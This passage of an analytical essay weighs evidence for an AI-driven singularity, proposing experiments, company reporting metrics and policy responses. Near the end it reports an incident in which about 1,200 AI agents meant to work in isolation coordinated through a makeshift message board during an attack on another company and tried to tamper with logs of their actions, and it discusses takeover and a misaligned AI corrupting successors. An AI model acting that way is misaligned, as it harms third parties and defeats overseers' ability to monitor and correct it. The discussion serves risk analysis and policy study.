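As a singularity approached, the uncertainty about its date would shrink in calendar time, but only in proportion to the time remaining. Li and colleagues prove this for their model with all the parameters known. If each improvement doubles capability, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and there is a 90% chance that the actual time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that doubling time.

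With a doubling time of 4.5 months, a singularity would arrive in 19 months on average, with a range of 10 to 32 months. Once the doubling time has fallen to one month, the average is 4.2 months and the range is 2.1 to 7.1. The latest plausible date is still more than three times as far away as the earliest, because each improvement speeds everything up by the same factor. A later stage is therefore a faster copy of an earlier one, with the same relative amount of randomness.

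Not knowing the parameters makes the timing of a singularity much harder to predict. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution of values for the returns to research effort, r, based on one published estimate. About a quarter of the distribution lies below 1, where no singularity occurs. Among the values above 1, half lead to a singularity within 17 months, but 15 percent take more than five years and 7 percent more than ten. Because r could be only just above 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even assuming that a singularity will occur. Measuring r better can reduce this part of the uncertainty.

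### Varying researchers and chips separately

History is a poor guide to r because AI companies added researchers and chips at the same time. Experiments could separate their effects. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes random computing budgets, which would show the effect of chips. A second experiment could hold chips fixed and vary labour, which is now easier because AI agents can supply it.

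Such an experiment is more informative when it varies the inputs widely. With equal weights for labour and computing power and a fixed supply of chips, doubling the research team multiplies output by 1.33 if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1 and by 1.46 if it is 2. These results are so close that an experiment this small would be nearly useless. A team 100 times larger would multiply output by 2, 10 or 30 respectively, which would make the three cases easy to distinguish. The value of σ largely determines how many orders of magnitude a software-driven explosion could last, but Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying that there is "no good estimate of this key parameter".

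If a team with a hundred times as many agents produced disappointing results, the cause could be either a shortage of chips or agents duplicating one another's work. Researchers could test this by giving another team of that size a hundred times the chips as well. If it still produced much less than a hundred times the output, the problem would be duplication or coordination.

Ho and Whitfill suggest two further tests. Researchers could develop algorithms in small training runs and check whether they still help in large ones. They could also measure how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. If much of it came from data, a software-driven explosion would be less likely.

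The experiments have practical as well as theoretical limits. Testing whether an idea works at the scale of the largest models requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Tests with a team of today's agents also can't show how much a more intelligent team would discover. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the whole approach and preferred to study what stops AI from doing research work now, such as its need for many examples and its inability to keep learning on the job. That would help with the fourth claim and with forecasts of full automation, but it can't replace the experiments because it wouldn't measure the returns to research effort after automation.

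### What the companies could report

Some of the most useful figures already exist inside AI companies. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Doubling times alone are not enough. Suppose one company releases a system twice as capable every three months, and another releases one sixteen times as capable every year. Both double their capability every three months on average, so they are equally good evidence of rapid growth. But the first company already completes each round of improvement in a quarter of the time. Only a series of generation times would show whether rounds are still getting shorter or have reached a floor, which is what the sixth claim depends on.

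To estimate r, researchers also need to know how a company divides its research spending. Chan and colleagues ask for separate figures on people, computing power for experiments and computing power for the AI systems that do research. They note that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

A more detailed proposal came six months earlier from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. It contains 14 metrics, several of which bear directly on the difference between rapid growth and self-sustaining acceleration:

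- The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. This measures software progress, ideally for both training and running models.
- The number of researchers, the division of computing power between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on computing power. Companies could report these fairly easily.
- The time that researchers spend on each kind of work, recorded by software. This would take more effort and raises privacy problems.
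- The performance of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. This gives the most direct evidence of AI's contribution, but skilled participants are expensive.

No single number would be enough. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on computing power, AI could be replacing its researchers, or the company could just be training larger models. If software progress also sped up while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments barely changed, self-improvement would be a much better explanation. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so the proposal allows companies to report them confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry totals. Outsiders can already estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources.

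Better reporting would help only if people knew what the numbers implied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the companies have published figures on AI's role in their research without proposing thresholds at which those figures would trigger limits. Similarly, unless both sides in the singularity dispute say in advance what value of r or what generation time would change their minds, each can interpret any new figure as support for its own view.

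### Who has to prove what?

Sceptics as well as believers make claims that go beyond the data, and whoever makes such a claim has the burden of proof. Sceptics need only point to the missing steps to argue that nobody has shown a singularity to be likely, but if they predict that the feedback loop will die out, they are forecasting returns, bottlenecks and generation times, and need evidence for that.

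The evidence that an acceleration would fade is weaker than many sceptics suppose. A METR research note by two economists lists the main reasons why it might, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. The economists find no overwhelming evidence for any of these and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They say they know least about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

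A singularity is not probable just because it cannot be ruled out. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance that acceleration becomes self-sustaining, an 80 percent chance that it then lasts through several orders of magnitude, and an 80 percent chance that the result is a break in human history. The chance of all three is 51 percent. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all three falls to 12.5 percent. Anyone confident of the whole sequence has to be very confident of every step, and the last two steps have the least evidence to support them.

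The detection result also means that apparently steady growth gives a sceptic a weak argument against an acceleration early on, but a strong one later. Under the ideal conditions above, with improvements of 10 percent, the best test would still be wrong about 37 percent of the time after ten improvements and 17 percent after twenty. If an observer starts with even odds and the test indicates steady progress after ten improvements, the chance of an acceleration falls only from 50 to 37 percent. After thirty improvements, the same result would reduce it to about 5 percent.

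Slower growth in the computing power that companies use to train AI may provide a natural test. METR has studied reasons to expect such a slowdown. If it happens and software progress keeps speeding up anyway, the case for a self-sustaining loop becomes much stronger. If progress slows too, most of the earlier acceleration probably came from companies buying more computing power.

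## Which conclusions about risk and policy depend on a singularity?

Governments and donors can't wait for a natural test before deciding what to do about AI. But many of the conclusions people draw from the singularity also follow from weaker claims. The table shows how much growth each of five common conclusions depends on.

| Conclusion | Growth it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI will exceed humans at most tasks | Capability keeps rising until it gets there | No ceiling below the human level |
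| Institutions will have too little time to respond | Capability rises faster than institutions can adapt | The effects arrive about as fast as the capability |
| One developer could gain a decisive lead | Very fast or accelerating growth | Rivals can't catch up by copying, and a lead in AI brings power |
| A single failure could be irreversible | No particular rate | An AI system, or someone using one, has enough destructive power |
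| Money should move from other causes to AI risk | Depends on which danger the donor fears | Extra money reduces that danger |

None of the five strictly requires a singularity, but a singularity would make most of them more likely.

### Time to respond

Human ability is finite, so AI can surpass it with any growth exponent, and the exponent affects only when this happens. Progress may also be uneven. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does in general, which would give society more time.

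Whether institutions can keep up depends on the pace of AI progress. Suppose a new law takes two years to write, pass and put into effect. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every three months, it will rise 256-fold in that time without the doubling rate speeding up.

Ord makes a similar point with a constant speed-up. If human researchers alone would have moved AI along the path A(t), research at ten times the speed moves it along A(10t), or a decade of human-only progress every year. Exponential progress stays exponential, with a growth rate ten times as high, and nothing becomes infinite. Ord thinks this speed-up alone would bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

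An immediate tenfold speed-up could at first leave less time than an explosion would. In the worked example with r at 1.39, the pace takes 17 months to become ten times as fast, and AI makes 3.4 years' worth of progress in that time. An immediate tenfold speed-up would produce 14 years' worth in the same 17 months. But the assumption is extreme, since a tenfold speed-up already counts as an intelligence explosion in the usual sense. Ord's example shows that the danger can arise without a singularity, but only with a speed-up far beyond the rough doubling METR found at Anthropic.

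*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the same tenfold average to technology in general, as "a century in a decade". It discusses challenges ranging from AI takeover and destructive technologies to the governance of space.

A speed-up is most dangerous when it is uneven. Ord expects AI capabilities to accelerate more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to understand what is happening. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, so the gap between them might not widen. Slow adoption of AI across the economy offers little protection, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone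 else to adopt it.

Progress can be continuous and still fast, but the forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* says that people often confuse this with a sudden jump. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is known for defending the continuous view. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected world output to double within four years (19 percent annual growth) before it ever doubled within one (100 percent). Yet in November 2026 he said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. His warning shows that someone can reject a sudden jump and still be alarmed, though it rests on very rapid progress in the near future and so doesn't show that today's pace is dangerous.

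### A decisive lead

Thorstad attributes the best-known argument for existential risk from AI to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In this argument, an intelligence explosion puts one project far ahead before its rivals can react. The project's AI system then becomes a "singleton", a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world. The argument also assumes that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to seek power. Thorstad replies that slower growth gives rivals time to compete and humanity time to react, so anyone who drops the premise of an intelligence explosion needs another reason to expect a singleton.

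The value of a lead depends strongly on the growth curve. In the next table, a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind.

| Growth of capability | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.2 times, constant |
| Doubles every three months | 2 times, constant |
| Ten times as fast as that | 1,024 times, constant |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2), two years before the singularity | 1.1 times |
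| Hyperbolic, one month before | 4 times |
| Hyperbolic, one day before | 92 times |

Under steady exponential growth, the leader's relative advantage does not grow, which supports Thorstad. But if that growth is ten times faster, the same head start in time gives a thousandfold advantage instead of a twofold one. Ord therefore thinks faster self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, with or without a singularity.

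The table assumes that the rival stays three months behind. If the rival can copy the leader's methods, the lag may shrink as progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues agree that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve a balance of power. How much power a thousandfold advantage would bring is also unclear, since that depends on the scale.

If states believe an intelligence explosion is coming, fear of a rival's decisive lead could do harm even if nobody ever gains one. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that this prospect could prompt rivals to threaten or attack it first.

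### Failures that nobody can undo

An existential catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad points out that this is a high bar. Researchers increasingly agree that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has argued that AI poses an existential risk even without a singularity, through more ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad answers that Carlsmith has yet to show in enough detail how these abilities could destroy humanity.

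This is Thorstad's strongest objection, because faster growth in a benchmark does not answer it. The forum post *Why are we worried about ASI if current techniques will not lead* takes the objection further, complaining that people who set the intelligence explosion aside can list only small problems that resemble those of other technologies and that society can handle in normal ways.

That goes too far, because a disaster can be enormous and irreversible without ending humanity. The economist Noah Smith says almost every AI safety discussion he comes across in San Francisco and on technology blogs is about an intelligence explosion and whether to slow AI down to prevent one. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he writes that he has grown "increasingly skeptical" that this is the right discussion to have.

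In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), Smith calls protection against AI-designed pathogens the most pressing issue facing humanity. Natural viruses kill people by accident as they reproduce, but someone with AI's help could design a virus to kill. Naam, his coauthor, shares this concern but doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. The risk they describe requires an AI system that is very good at one branch of biology and a person willing to misuse it, but not AI that improves itself or progress that speeds up.

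Faster growth would make failures harder to learn from. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board during the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. People recovered, and developers can use the incident to improve their safeguards if they have time before much stronger systems arrive. Ord warns that bigger jumps between models would take this opportunity away.

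He also worries that a single AI system with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. For that to happen, AI would have to do much of the work of building the next system, but progress would not have to accelerate.

### Where the money goes

According to Thorstad, the singularity hypothesis helped shift charitable giving from global health and development aid towards preventing an AI catastrophe. The shift came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. If growth is likely to be slower than hypothesized, the case for concern about existential risk is weaker, and so is the case for this funding.

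Part of Thorstad's argument is that if the danger is distant, research on today's systems may be of little use, just as safety methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades might be irrelevant to modern AI. Future generations would also know more and have more money, and might have less extreme poverty to deal with.

This part of the argument has held up least well. Thorstad applies it only to distant threats, but rapid growth can bring a threat close without a singularity. In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, Harris also limits the conclusion about funding to concern based on something like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover donors who give because they fear engineered pandemics.

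A donor who accepts that argument still has to decide what probability is low enough to ignore. Suppose a donation to AI safety does 20 times as much good as the best alternative if an explosion is coming, and half as much if it isn't. AI safety is then the better choice if the chance of an explosion exceeds 2.6 percent. If the donation does only three times as much good in an explosion, the threshold is 20 percent. Thorstad's doubts could easily change the decision in the second case but perhaps not in the first. Nobody knows the multiplier, and it could be below one if an explosion came too fast for the money to help.

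Thorstad draws a more moderate conclusion about windfall clauses, which would require technology companies to share profits above a certain level. He thinks these clauses are among the most important policies of the day if a singularity is coming, and still important but less urgent if it isn't.

### What an explosion would add

Chan and colleagues give three ways in which an intelligence explosion would increase the risks of advanced AI:

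- Dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, leaving less time to avoid them or adapt.
- Human oversight would weaken. As people did less of the research, they would lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.
- Checks on power would erode. Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A government that automated its key functions would also need fewer people to cooperate with it.

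These effects are uncertain. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the development of new technology, and AI could also speed up safety research.

Only the loss of time depends on speed. A company that handed all its research to AI over twenty years would still lose expertise, and a government could automate its functions gradually. Narayanan therefore thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck in AI research. He also thinks a fully closed loop of self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power or superintelligence itself. Such a rule would make sense even if the loop were slow.

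Chan and colleagues want policymakers to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects. The next table lists some of their main proposals, with an assessment of each.

| Proposal | Value if growth is only rapid | What an explosion would change |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report on automation and the pace of progress | High, because governments otherwise can't tell which case they are in | Yearly reports would come too late |
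| Independent experts test systems before companies use them internally | High, because internal agents have already attacked another company | A missed flaw could spread through many generations within months |
| Governments prepare emergency plans and biological defences | High, because these can take years to build | There would be no time to begin afterwards |
| Laws restrict how governments use AI | High, because slow automation can also concentrate power | Leaders could gain power before courts reacted |
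| Regulators limit how much capability may rise in a given period | Low, if the limit is above the current pace | The limit would become one of the main brakes |
| States plan how to deter rivals from scaling up automated research | Low, and the plans could provoke conflict | Deterrence might prevent a dangerous race |

The limit on capability would work like insurance against much faster progress. If regulators allowed one doubling a month, a company whose systems doubled in capability every three months would be restricted only if its progress became more than three times as fast. But regulators would need a scale that developers couldn't easily manipulate. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except its favourite.

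*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a strategy from the research organization RAND. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. The measures include tools for monitoring the most advanced systems at home and abroad, technology for verifying possible agreements, and plans for a crisis. Most of these would be useful under rapid growth even without a singularity.

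### Mistakes in both directions

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many people who work on AI safety expect AI to automate AI research, become superintelligent and transform the world, all very soon. Williams notes that each of these expectations combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

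Doubts about a singularity are easily mistaken for doubts about rapid progress, as a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows. The post assumes that designing better machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, so that intelligence grows at a speed proportional to its own logarithm. There would then be no explosion, and intelligence would grow roughly as T log T over time T, which the post describes as "barely more than linear".

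The argument from diminishing returns in chess answers Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and answers it well, but it is misleading as a description of progress. The diminishing returns appear in Elo ratings, which are logarithms of playing strength. If a program's rating grew as T log T, its strength would grow faster than any exponential, though still without a singularity. An argument against an explosion can therefore be correct and still allow extremely rapid progress.

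Some people make the opposite mistake and treat rapid progress as proof of a singularity. Narayanan reports that people drew conclusions about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence from Anthropic's chart of the share of its research that AI leads. He objects that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, make progress faster or start a self-improving loop.

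His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that AI has had a larger effect on AI research, where progress does seem to have sped up. But a chart of the share of work that AI leads can't show whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
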